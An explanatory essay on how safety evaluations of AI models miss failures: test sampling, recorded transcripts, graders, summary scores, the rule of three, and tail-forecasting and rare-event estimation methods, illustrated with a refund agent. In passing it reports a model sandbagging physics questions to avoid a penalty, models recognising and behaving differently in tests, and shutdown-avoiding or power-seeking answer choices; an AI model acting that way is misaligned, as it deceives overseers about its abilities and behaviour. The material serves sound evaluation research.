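# How the choice of test inputs and of what is read from them can hide an AI model's failures

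## What a safety test samples and what it reads

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does things it should not do, such as helping with a weapon, leaking private data or spending money without permission. Developers usually test their own models before release, and government institutes and independent groups run further tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments rely partly on the results when they make decisions about releases. But a test can reveal only the failures that its inputs provoke and its records show. A model can therefore pass every test and still fail in use, even if the testers are honest and the model has not changed.

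Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a model's test results and its real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". They attribute it to three problems. Many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) do not measure what their makers claim, benchmark scores predict real behaviour poorly, and nobody can foresee every way a model will fail. One study they cite found that models fine-tuned to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise a test, has also made testing harder because the model may behave differently when it recognises one.

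*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 primary studies and sorts them into eight streams of evidence, from benchmark validity to governance. Its organising hypothesis is that safety scores are proxies, and that a proxy can improve while the thing it stands for stays the same or gets worse. The paper does not claim a single cause. The accompanying audit of ten models is thin evidence (13 of its 70 cells are estimates). The paper's list of what a safety protocol has to specify is more useful in practice, and it matches the steps of an evaluation well.

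### The four steps

Suppose a shop plans to use a language model as a customer-service agent, with access to customer files and a tool that issues refunds. Before launch, the shop runs 3,000 test conversations, keeps the agent's final message from each, and checks that message against the order and the refund policy. All 3,000 pass. The test had four steps: the shop drew inputs, ran the model, recorded part of what the model did, and graded the records and summarised the grades.

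An evaluation draws its inputs from a test distribution, a probability distribution that may be stated or only implied. The shop's staff implied one by choosing to write short conversations about common complaints, even though nobody wrote down a probability. The deployment distribution is the distribution of inputs the agent will meet in real use. The two can differ greatly, and often nobody designed the first with the second in mind. *Measuring what matters*, a review of language-model benchmarks, reports that 38% of benchmarks reuse existing benchmarks or exams. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a related finding from Bean and colleagues that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means taking the items that were easiest to get.

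In red teaming, people or programs search for inputs that make the model fail, changing their inputs as they learn instead of drawing them from a fixed distribution. Ulurmak and Kurban observe that this is the better way to discover failures, but that it can't show how common they are without a model of how the inputs were sampled. A benchmark does give a failure rate, which is valid for its own distribution of inputs.

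The second step, running the model, looks mechanical. It isn't, because a language model does not have one answer to an input. It gives a distribution of outputs, from which each run takes a sample. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of an input as the probability that a sampled output shows a given behaviour:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{LLM}}(x)}\,[\,B(o) = 1\,]$$

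Here $x$ is the input, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{LLM}}(x)$ is the model's distribution of outputs for it, and $B(o)$ equals 1 when the output $o$ shows the behaviour. A single output shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time, while the elicitation probability $p(x)$ can be anywhere from 0 to 1. If it is 0.2, a test that takes one output will miss the behaviour four times out of five on average. Jones and colleagues found many inputs with small but non-zero probabilities, often below 0.01, including requests that the model refuses on nearly every run.

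In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how much that choice matters by putting 876 harmful requests to four small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters), at four temperatures and with five random seeds each. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, and the seed fixes the random draws. Another model labelled each of the twenty outputs per request as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. For 18 to 28% of the requests, depending on the model tested, the twenty labels were not all the same. Some of this variation comes from mixing temperatures, but at a constant temperature of 1.0, the label still varied between seeds for roughly 13 to 24% of requests. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single output agreed with the verdict from the full set of samples 92.5% of the time.

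There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Even at temperature 0, where outputs should hardly vary, 5 to 12% of the requests flipped, and Larsen attributes part of that to noise in the labelling model. The flips were also concentrated among requests whose harm is debatable, especially those for copyrighted text. It is unclear from the experiment whether much larger models flip as often.

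### What the evaluator keeps, and what becomes of it

The observation interface is the part of the model's behaviour that the evaluator records. It includes the final answer and may also include the tool calls or the internal activations (the numbers the network computes while producing its output). The transcript is the full record of an agent's run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results. It may include a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards its answer. An evaluator with black-box access sees only inputs and outputs, while one with white-box access also sees weights or activations.

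These choices matter more for agents than for chatbots, because much of an agent's behaviour happens before its last message. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may say at the end that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide a run into inputs, execution and outputs, and stress that two runs can have identical outputs even if the agent acted differently along the way. The costly actions they collected from published logs include agents refunding or charging customers more than double the correct amount. There is also a formal theory of which differences an evaluator can detect. In that theory, as *What Lies Beyond Perception*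 (2026) puts it, a passed test gives a lower bound and never an upper one.

The last step turns records into a number. A grader, which can be a rule, program, person or model, labels each record as a failure or not. Anthropic sketches a set of graders for a refund agent much like the shop's. A language model judges the tone. One grader checks whether the database lists the ticket as resolved and the refund as processed, and another checks whether the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than 100 and sent a confirmation. The conversation may take at most ten turns.

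This test is much better than the shop's because it would catch an excessive refund that the closing message leaves out. It would still pass an agent that also opened a stranger's file, because the tool check lists only required calls, not forbidden ones. The transcript would show that the file was opened, but no grader would check for it. The test is also capped at ten turns, so it can't show how the agent behaves in turn fifty.

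The evaluator computes a summary score from the labels, such as a failure rate or a refusal rate. The score can depend heavily on the formula. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task scores about 98% if one success in three attempts is enough, but 42% if all three must succeed. Most summaries also treat every failure as equal. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that 79% of the benchmarks it reviews reduce safety to pass/fail rates and ignore severity. In an example from Kirgis and colleagues, one coding agent fails through a small syntax error and another by deleting an entire branch of the code repository, and a pass/fail rate counts the two failures equally.

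The list by Ulurmak and Kurban has six items, most of which belong clearly to one step. The attacker's access and the number of attempts govern how the evaluator draws inputs. The model version, system prompt, sampling settings and tool permissions determine what the evaluator runs. Grading depends on the definition of forbidden behaviour and the rule for judging partial compliance. A measure of how often the model refuses harmless requests belongs in the summary. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that if any of these is missing, two attack success rates that look comparable may measure different things. The list does not cover which part of a run the evaluator keeps. This omission is serious for the refund agent, though it hardly matters for a chatbot that answers in one message.

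### When a failure reaches the score

For a failure to show up, the tester has to draw an input that can provoke it, and the model has to produce it on that run. The record must then contain it, the grader must label it as a failure, and the summary must leave it visible. All but the last of these conditions fit into one expression. Let $v(x)$ be the share of failing runs on input $x$ whose record shows the failure, and $g(x)$ the share of those that the grader labels correctly. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that one test run yields a failure label is

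$$r = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{test}}}\,[\,p(x)\,v(x)\,g(x)\,]$$

while the rate at which real users meet the failure is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{deploy}}}\,[\,p(x)\,]$$

The factors multiply, so if any one of them is zero, the product is zero. The failure region is the set of inputs on which the model fails with non-negligible probability. A coverage gap is a part of that region where the evaluation cannot detect failures, either because it does not sample those inputs or because it does not record the evidence of failure ($v(x) = 0$).

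Suppose the shop's agent, with its 3,000 passes, has three faults. On a rare kind of order, it refunds the wrong amount and states that amount in its final message. In conversations of more than forty messages, it starts to grant refunds that the policy forbids, and it reports these in its final message too. It also sometimes opens another customer's file, then writes only "refund issued". The rates below are invented, the test conversations all stop at ten messages, and the grader correctly judges everything it is shown.

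| Failure | Share of real conversations | Expected cases in 3,000 tests | Expected failure labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong amount on a rare kind of order | 0.01% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Forbidden refunds in long conversations | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Opening another customer's file | 2% | 60 | 0 |

Sampling hides the wrong amounts because 3,000 draws will probably miss an event that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. More tests of the same kind would eventually find one, and statistics can be used to calculate which failure rates a clean run of a given length rules out. This mismatch in scale is common. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models process billions a day.

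Drawing also hides the forbidden refunds, but here more tests would not help. Three million short conversations contain no long one. The length of the conversation is a trigger, a feature of the input on which a failure depends. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, writes the risk in deployment for such a case as

$$R_{\text{dep}} = p_{\text{dep}}\,\ell_1 + (1 - p_{\text{dep}})\,\ell_0$$

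where $p_{\text{dep}}$ is the share of real inputs with the trigger, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the expected losses with and without it. If 3% of real conversations pass forty messages, and the agent breaks the policy in 20% of those and in none of the others, the result is 0.03 × 0.2 = 0.006, the 0.6% in the table. The shop's tests contain the trigger with probability zero, so they measure only $\ell_0$. One of Srivastava's own examples is a self-driving car whose test data include little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time.

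The test inputs were adequate for the opened files, since about sixty of the 3,000 test runs would be expected to contain the breach. The recording step loses it, because the final message reads the same whether or not the agent looked at a stranger's data. If the shop kept the tool calls and its grader recognised half of the breaches, it would get about thirty failure labels. The summary could still hide them, because thirty failures in 3,000 make a pass rate of 99%, which looks good if the summary doesn't say what the failures were.

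### Two problems that look similar

People often discuss coverage gaps together with two other defects of evaluations, but it helps to treat the three separately because their remedies differ.

Under-elicitation occurs when a model has an ability that the test's prompts or tools do not draw out. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can carry out cyberattacks but forgets to give it a tool it needs. The test includes the right task and accurately records that the model failed, but the tester would be wrong to conclude that the model lacks the ability. Kirgis and colleagues cite work in which adding missing tools frequently improved performance by more than 10%. They also cite a case of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly because it expected a penalty for doing too well. A coverage gap, by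 contrast, concerns failures that the model would produce in use, whatever its abilities.

The border is somewhat blurry. Kirgis and colleagues discuss a limit on how much text an agent may produce, which can stop it halfway through an attack. The limit spoils a measurement of the best the model can do. If the tester instead wants to know how this exact configuration performs, the measurement is sound, but real users may not run the same configuration.

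The other defect is a wrong reference answer. If the shop's answer key still contains last year's return period, the grader will mark correct refunds as failures and may pass refusals that cheat the customer. Someone has to correct the key, since more varied conversations or fuller records won't fix it. The effect on scores can be large. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a scoring bug in the agent benchmark HCAST led to a 16% underestimate for Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5. In their own study of τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark of simulated airline service, errors and ambiguities in the tasks lowered a measure of consistent success by nearly half.

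Wrong reference answers often produce odd results. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more likely to be broken than the model incapable. It also describes a flight-booking task that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. Anyone who reads such failures one by one will notice that something is off, but nobody has a reason to look into the refund agent's score of 3,000 out of 3,000.

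## Failures too rare to appear in the sample

Even if the shop's test conversations had come from the same distribution as its customers' conversations, the test could still miss rare failures because it is small.

Let $p$ be the failure rate averaged over all inputs, and suppose the tests are independent. One test passes with probability $1-p$, so all $m$ of them pass with probability

$$(1-p)^m \approx e^{-pm}.$$

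The shop's agent refunds the wrong amount in one conversation out of 10,000. The chance that 3,000 tests include no wrong refund is $0.9999^{3000}$, or 74%. The shop would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Evaluators usually need the reverse calculation. They have a clean run and want to know how high the failure rate could still be. By convention, they look for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Setting $(1-p)^m = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

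$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

Under the statistical rule of three, no failures in $m$ tests gives a 95% upper bound of about $3/m$ on the failure rate. For 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%. If customers use the agent a million times a day, the shop's perfect score is compatible with 1,000 failures a day. To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the shop would need three million clean tests, equal to three days of real traffic.

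The bound means that if the failure rate were 0.1% or more, the test would find no failures at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate is below 0.1% with 95% probability, since that probability also depends on how likely failures were before anyone tested. The bound applies only to failures that are recorded and that the grader catches. If the grader misses half of the failures, the true rate could be 0.2%, and there is no bound for the unrecorded file openings.

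### Repeating a prompt is not a new test

Writing prompts takes longer than running them, so testers may reach 3,000 tests by running 30 prompts 100 times each. This makes them more likely to miss failures that only a few requests trigger. Suppose that 1% of customer requests make the agent fail half the time, and that the rest never do. The overall failure rate is then 0.5%, and 3,000 independently drawn requests would miss the problem with a probability of about 3 in 10 million. With only 30 requests, there is a 74% chance that none of them can trigger the failure, however many times each is run.

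In general, if the evaluator runs each of $m/k$ prompts $k$ times, the chance of a clean record is

$$\left(\mathbb{E}_x\big[(1-p(x))^k\big]\right)^{m/k} \;\ge\; \left(1-\mathbb{E}_x[p(x)]\right)^m,$$

where $p(x)$ is the elicitation probability of prompt $x$. The inequality is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For $k$ above 1, the two sides are equal only if every prompt has the same elicitation probability, and the more the probabilities vary, the more often repeated runs will miss a failure that fresh prompts would have caught.

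Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the model under test, and estimated how likely each wording was to produce a harmful answer. Rewording could change that probability by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer, but the chance rose to 19% for the worst of the 25 rewordings. Even a very precise measurement on one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from its close paraphrases.

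Repetition is useful for measuring the elicitation probability of a particular prompt. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When Llama 3.1 8B produced one output per request, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it produced 10,000 outputs per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. False alarms could account for some of the increase. A grader that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if all 10,000 answers to each request were harmless. But Olmo-3-7B, another of the five models, reached only 17.9% with the same grader, so false alarms probably don't explain most of Llama's figure.

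### Forecasting from near misses

Queries with elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion will both usually pass, although the first is a near miss. Jones and colleagues use such near misses to forecast failures in deployments much larger than the test. They measure how the highest elicitation probabilities rise with the number of queries and extend the trend.

Let $Q_p(n)$ be the threshold that the top $1/n$ of queries reach:

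$$\Pr_{x}\,[\,p(x) \ge Q_p(n)\,] = \frac{1}{n}.$$

The top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $Q_p(100)$, for example, and a deployment of $n$ queries will on average contain one that reaches $Q_p(n)$. From these thresholds Jones and colleagues forecast three measures of risk:

- The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the $n$ deployment queries, $\max_i p(x_i)$. The forecast for it is simply $Q_p(n)$.
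- The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold $\tau$, so that they produce the behaviour routinely. If $Q_p(n') = \tau$, the behaviour frequency is $1/n'$.
- The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the $n$ queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each of them once, $1-\prod_i (1-p(x_i))$.

If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behaviour, no single query looks dangerous, and the behaviour frequency (the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold) is zero at any sensible threshold. But the aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of them elicits the behaviour, is 63%.

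To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues first turn each elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. The score rises with the probability but has no upper or lower limit, so a straight line through the scores can never forecast a probability above 1. They then rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many draws follows one of three families of distribution, whatever distribution the draws came from. One of the three is the Gumbel distribution. With location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$, the chance that a Gumbel variable exceeds $\psi$ is

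$$1 - e^{-e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta}} \approx e^{-(\psi-\mu)/\beta} \quad \text{for large } \psi.$$

The logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in $\psi$. So if the scores have a Gumbel-like tail, then far enough out

$$\log \Pr(\text{score} > \psi) = a\psi + b, \qquad a < 0.$$

Write $Q$ for the score that the top $1/n$ of queries exceed. By definition the probability at $Q$ is $1/n$, and therefore

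$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ + b \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

Equation 5 in the paper has $\log n - b$ in the numerator, with the sign of $b$ reversed. Jones and colleagues estimate $a$ and $b$ by least squares from the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. They then turn the forecast score back into a probability with $Q_p(n) = e^{-e^{-Q}}$.

Suppose an evaluation finds that the top 1% of queries have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-6}$ and the top 0.1% at least $10^{-4}$. A line through these two points gives the following forecasts.

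| Queries ($n$) | $-\ln Q_p(n)$ | $Q_p(n)$ | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | forecast |

Each tenfold increase in queries cuts $-\ln Q_p(n)$ by a third. If the probability had instead kept rising a hundredfold each time, it would have reached 1% and then an absurd 100%. The fitted values are $a \approx -5.68$ and $b \approx -19.5$. With the printed sign, the forecast for 10,000 queries would be 99% instead of 0.2%. The sign is presumably a misprint, since the paper's forecasts could hardly have been accurate with it.

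The forecasts are sensitive to the measured points. If the top 0.1% threshold had been $3 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have fallen from 1.7% to about 0.3%. In an evaluation set of 1,000 queries, a single query determines that threshold.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous information. They chose 10 chemical and 9 biological substances. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a key fact about making or handling it. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They then split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for deployment. They compared each forecast with what the larger set contained.

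The Gumbel fit was compared with a simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to the $-\log p$ values of all the queries. The baseline's forecasts therefore depend mostly on ordinary queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

The Gumbel forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates matter more for safety because they give false reassurance. For behaviour frequency, the Gumbel fit was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the baseline by three to four.

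The misses could be large, though. The average error for worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses may not matter much, since most of the probabilities were tiny and the average absolute error was below 0.02. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

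A bigger worry is that, to avoid sampling, the team mostly computed the probability that the model would write one fixed sentence containing the dangerous fact. A model can reveal the same fact in many other words, so this probability understates the risk. They therefore ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries and searching the outputs for a keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 0.5. The highest scores often fell close to a straight line here too, but not for every substance.

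The team also tested forecasts of failures that need no malicious user. They generated 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer was, for example, power-seeking or avoided a shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing the bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. The advantage was much smaller on questions where no prompt in the evaluation set had pushed that probability above 0.5, with errors of 0.14 for the forecasts and 0.18 for the baseline. Those are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast.

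The forecasts can also help a red team decide whether to spend its budget on queries from a cheap model or from a better one that costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst query that each option would find, in 223 combinations of budget, price and evaluation size. The forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, while always picking the option that was more often better would have been right 54% of the time. That gain is modest, but the forecast was right 79% of the time when the two options' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, which is when a wrong choice would matter most.

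### When there are no near misses

The forecast assumes that the scores have a Gumbel-like tail and that the evaluation set is large enough to reach it. Jones and colleagues offer an analogy as a reason to expect this. A language model's loss falls along a smooth power law with longer training, and drawing more queries in search of the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. The experiments provide better support than this analogy.

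Some failures will not fit the pattern. Suppose the shop's agent gets the amount wrong on every order of the rare kind and on no other order. Then 3,000 tests will probably contain none of those orders, so every measured elicitation probability will be zero and the forecast will have no tail to extend. Because the forecast needs near misses, it is much better suited to a model that sometimes fails on many kinds of request than to one with a single hidden bug.

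Jones and colleagues also tested deployments at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation. The shop's first day, with a million conversations against 3,000 tests, would be within that range, but its first year would be about five orders of magnitude larger than the test. Their argument that going further would take only slightly more extrapolation on the plot seems optimistic, because the line is fitted to ten points and the overestimates in their red-teaming experiment grew with the length of the forecast. They did not study cases where test and deployment queries come from different distributions, and they note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

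### Estimating what sampling cannot reach

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computation, and Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling to reduce it. Wu and Hilton had already used importance sampling in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) on a closely related problem, which they called low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate how often a model's output has a given yes/no property, over a formally specified distribution of inputs, when the property is too rare to show up in a sample. Earlier research had posed the problem for image classifiers.

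Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating the probability of rare events in three very small transformers (the type of network behind current language models), with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and came in eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. The rare event was a particular target token being the model's top choice for the next token. For each model and kind of string, they picked 256 targets for which this probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, as measured on about 4.3 billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would almost always have given an estimate of zero.

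Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, in which the event is more common, and then corrects for the difference. If $D$ is the original distribution and $D'$ the altered one, then

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}[\text{event}] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D'}\left[\frac{D(x)}{D'(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{event}]\right].$$

An input that triggers the target behavior counts as a thousandth of a hit if it is a thousand times more likely under the altered distribution than under the original. Wu and Hilton tried two ways of altering the distribution. One treats each position separately and makes tokens more likely if they push the model towards the target. The other takes a random walk through whole strings, so it can also exploit combinations of tokens.

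Both versions have to find inputs that cause the event. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered distribution can produce every such input. But if the search never finds a region where the event happens, that region contributes nothing and the estimate comes out too low.

Activation extrapolation avoids the search. Wu and Hilton's main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's last internal activations on $n$ ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into a part along a direction that favours the target token and a remainder, then combines every first part with every remainder. This turns $n$ real activations into $n^2$ synthetic ones, so 65,536 real activations would yield about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. QLD estimates the target's probability as the share of synthetic activations that would produce it. The method assumes that the two parts are independent,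 so that a large value of one doesn't make a large value of the other more or less likely. The construction guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition, and the difference could matter most for rare events.

Both kinds of importance sampling beat QLD in the experiments, and QLD beat plain sampling. The version that treats positions separately did better on the smaller models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton still see a case for extrapolation, because search can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs its input's SHA-256 hash, a scrambled code that nobody knows how to reverse. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

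These experiments differ greatly from a safety evaluation. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike those in real text, and the event was a single token. As Wu and Hilton point out, anyone worried about a single token could filter it out.

Angell and colleagues bring importance sampling much closer to practical use. They keep the prompt fixed and estimate the probability that the model's full answer is harmful. They make harmful answers more common by adding a vector to the model's activations that weakens its tendency to refuse. They then sample answers from this altered model and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For a probability around $10^{-4}$, they needed only 500 samples, a number that would contain an average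 of 0.05 harmful answers under plain sampling.

Outside testers who lack access to the model's weights cannot use the method. It also relies on the altered model producing the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. Angell and colleagues mix some of the original model back in so that every answer remains possible, but 500 samples could still miss a kind of harmful answer that the altered model rarely gives.

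They then used their estimates, in place of the fixed sentence of Jones and colleagues, to forecast the worst query in a larger set, and the forecasts were close. But the test was easy, because they split 7,725 reworded requests at random, 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The deployment set was therefore little more than twice as large, and nearly every query in it had rewordings of the same request in the evaluation set.

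### Reaching a rare event in steps

Multilevel methods split one very rare event into a series of fairly common ones. The evaluator needs a score $s$ that rises as the model gets closer to failing, and a ladder of thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, the last of which is the failure itself. With $L_0 = -\infty$, the probability of failure is

$$\Pr(s \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1}).$$

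If one input in ten gets from each level to the next, eight levels give a failure probability of $10^{-8}$. Plain sampling would need 100 million inputs to produce one failure on average, while a multilevel method might use about a thousand at each level.

The evaluator scores a random set of inputs and sets the first threshold so that a tenth of them pass. After discarding the rest, the evaluator copies the inputs that passed and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that would take its score below the threshold. The evaluator then picks the next threshold from this new set and repeats the process until the threshold reaches the score that counts as a failure.

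Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply this to the test bed of Wu and Hilton. Changing text in small steps is awkward, so they change the model's last activations instead. The score is the margin by which the target token leads or trails its strongest competitor. To keep the changed activations realistic, the method uses a distribution fitted to activations from ordinary inputs. They chose a Student-t distribution, which allows more extreme values than the normal distribution. In their tuning runs, normal distributions typically gave a loss about five times as high.

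They also propose a new way to score the estimates. Wu and Hilton had used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio between the true probability and the estimate. It becomes infinite when the estimate is zero, and importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton got round this by adjusting every method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real evaluation. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$, the loss of Parulekar and Liu is

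$$B(q, \hat q) = \int_{q}^{\hat q} (t-q)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so an estimator gets the best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the loss penalizes the two kinds of error about equally. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, the formula is the Itakura–Saito loss, which gives a loss of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. When averaging over many targets, Parulekar and Liu also weight each loss so that the more common events don't dominate.

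Which method scores best depends on $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the multilevel method beat all the earlier ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, QLD scored best, because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events, and this loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. An estimate that is too low is usually the worse mistake when deciding whether to release a model, so the scoring that best suits safety favors QLD, which is older and takes less compute.

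The gains are also very uncertain. For the rarest tokens, the "true" probability is estimated from about four hits in 4.3 billion runs, with a standard error of 48%. Parulekar and Liu trace some of their method's worst underestimates to the fitted distribution, which had the wrong tail. That distribution also treats the coordinates of an activation as independent, which is a different independence assumption from QLD's. The activations the method reaches may not correspond to any possible text. Nobody knows yet whether the method works on models with more than four layers.

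### A multilevel method for models behind an API

A multilevel method can also work without access to a model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use one to estimate how often a prompt makes a model write far too much, which wastes computing power. They score each prompt by the length of the output, so they need only the model's responses. To generate a prompt, they draw a random point from a 200-dimensional space and use the vocabulary of a small open model to turn it into a string of 40 tokens. They can then change the prompt in small steps by moving the point.

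The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows the steps. Of the first 1,000 prompts, the top tenth produced at least 878 tokens. Each later level used 900 more runs, and the threshold for the top tenth rose to 1,719 and then to 8,118 tokens. About a third of the prompts that passed all three thresholds reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or roughly 3 in 10,000, after 3,700 runs.

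Plain sampling would have produced about one such output on average in the same number of runs, so its estimate would have been poor but not useless. For GPT-5.4, where the estimate was 1.3%, plain sampling would have been good enough. The method should save many more runs when the events are much rarer. Eshra and colleagues checked it against plain sampling in four settings and found good agreement, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

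Eshra and colleagues' tail estimates also depended heavily on the input distribution. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, 55% of prompts from one generator led to excessive output, compared with 0.9% from another. The prompts were also nothing like ordinary requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial ones sent to Claude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their numbers as a way to compare models on a common set of inputs, not as failure rates in real use.

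All multilevel methods rely on a score that small changes to the input can raise step by step until the failure occurs. Output length is one such score. For the refund agent, the amount by which a refund exceeds the policy might be another, since an overpayment of 5 could be a step towards one of 500. It is harder to think of a useful score for opening a stranger's file, which the agent either does or doesn't do. A failure that appears only with one exact phrase in the input would have the same problem.

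Importance sampling and multilevel methods both work by causing many failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. The shop could run such a test safely with a simulated payment system, but not with a live one. The paper instead keeps the forecasting approach of Jones and colleagues and trains agents so that their worst case is easier to forecast from a small set of tasks. Ordinary safety training would not necessarily do this. If it lowers every risk score by the same factor, the tail keeps its shape, and the forecast may still be too low.

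## Failures under conditions the test set leaves out

The shop's agent starts giving forbidden refunds only after forty messages, but every test conversation stops at ten. More tests of that length can't reveal these refunds, and neither can forecasts or importance sampling.

The rule of three also needs correcting. Suppose that a share $w$ of real conversations happens under conditions the tests never include, and that the tests match real use in every other way. The agent could fail in every one of the untested conversations, so after $m$ clean tests the 95% upper bound on its overall failure rate is

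$$R \le (1-w)\,\frac{3}{m} + w.$$

If 3% of real conversations pass forty messages, 3,000 tests without a violation give an upper bound of 3.1% on the rate at which the agent breaks the policy, instead of 0.1%. A thousand times as many tests would lower the bound only to 3.0%. This bound is pessimistic, since the agent breaks the policy in only a fifth of its long conversations. But the shop can't claim a lower bound unless it has some reason, apart from the tests, to think that the agent behaves in long conversations as it does in short ones.

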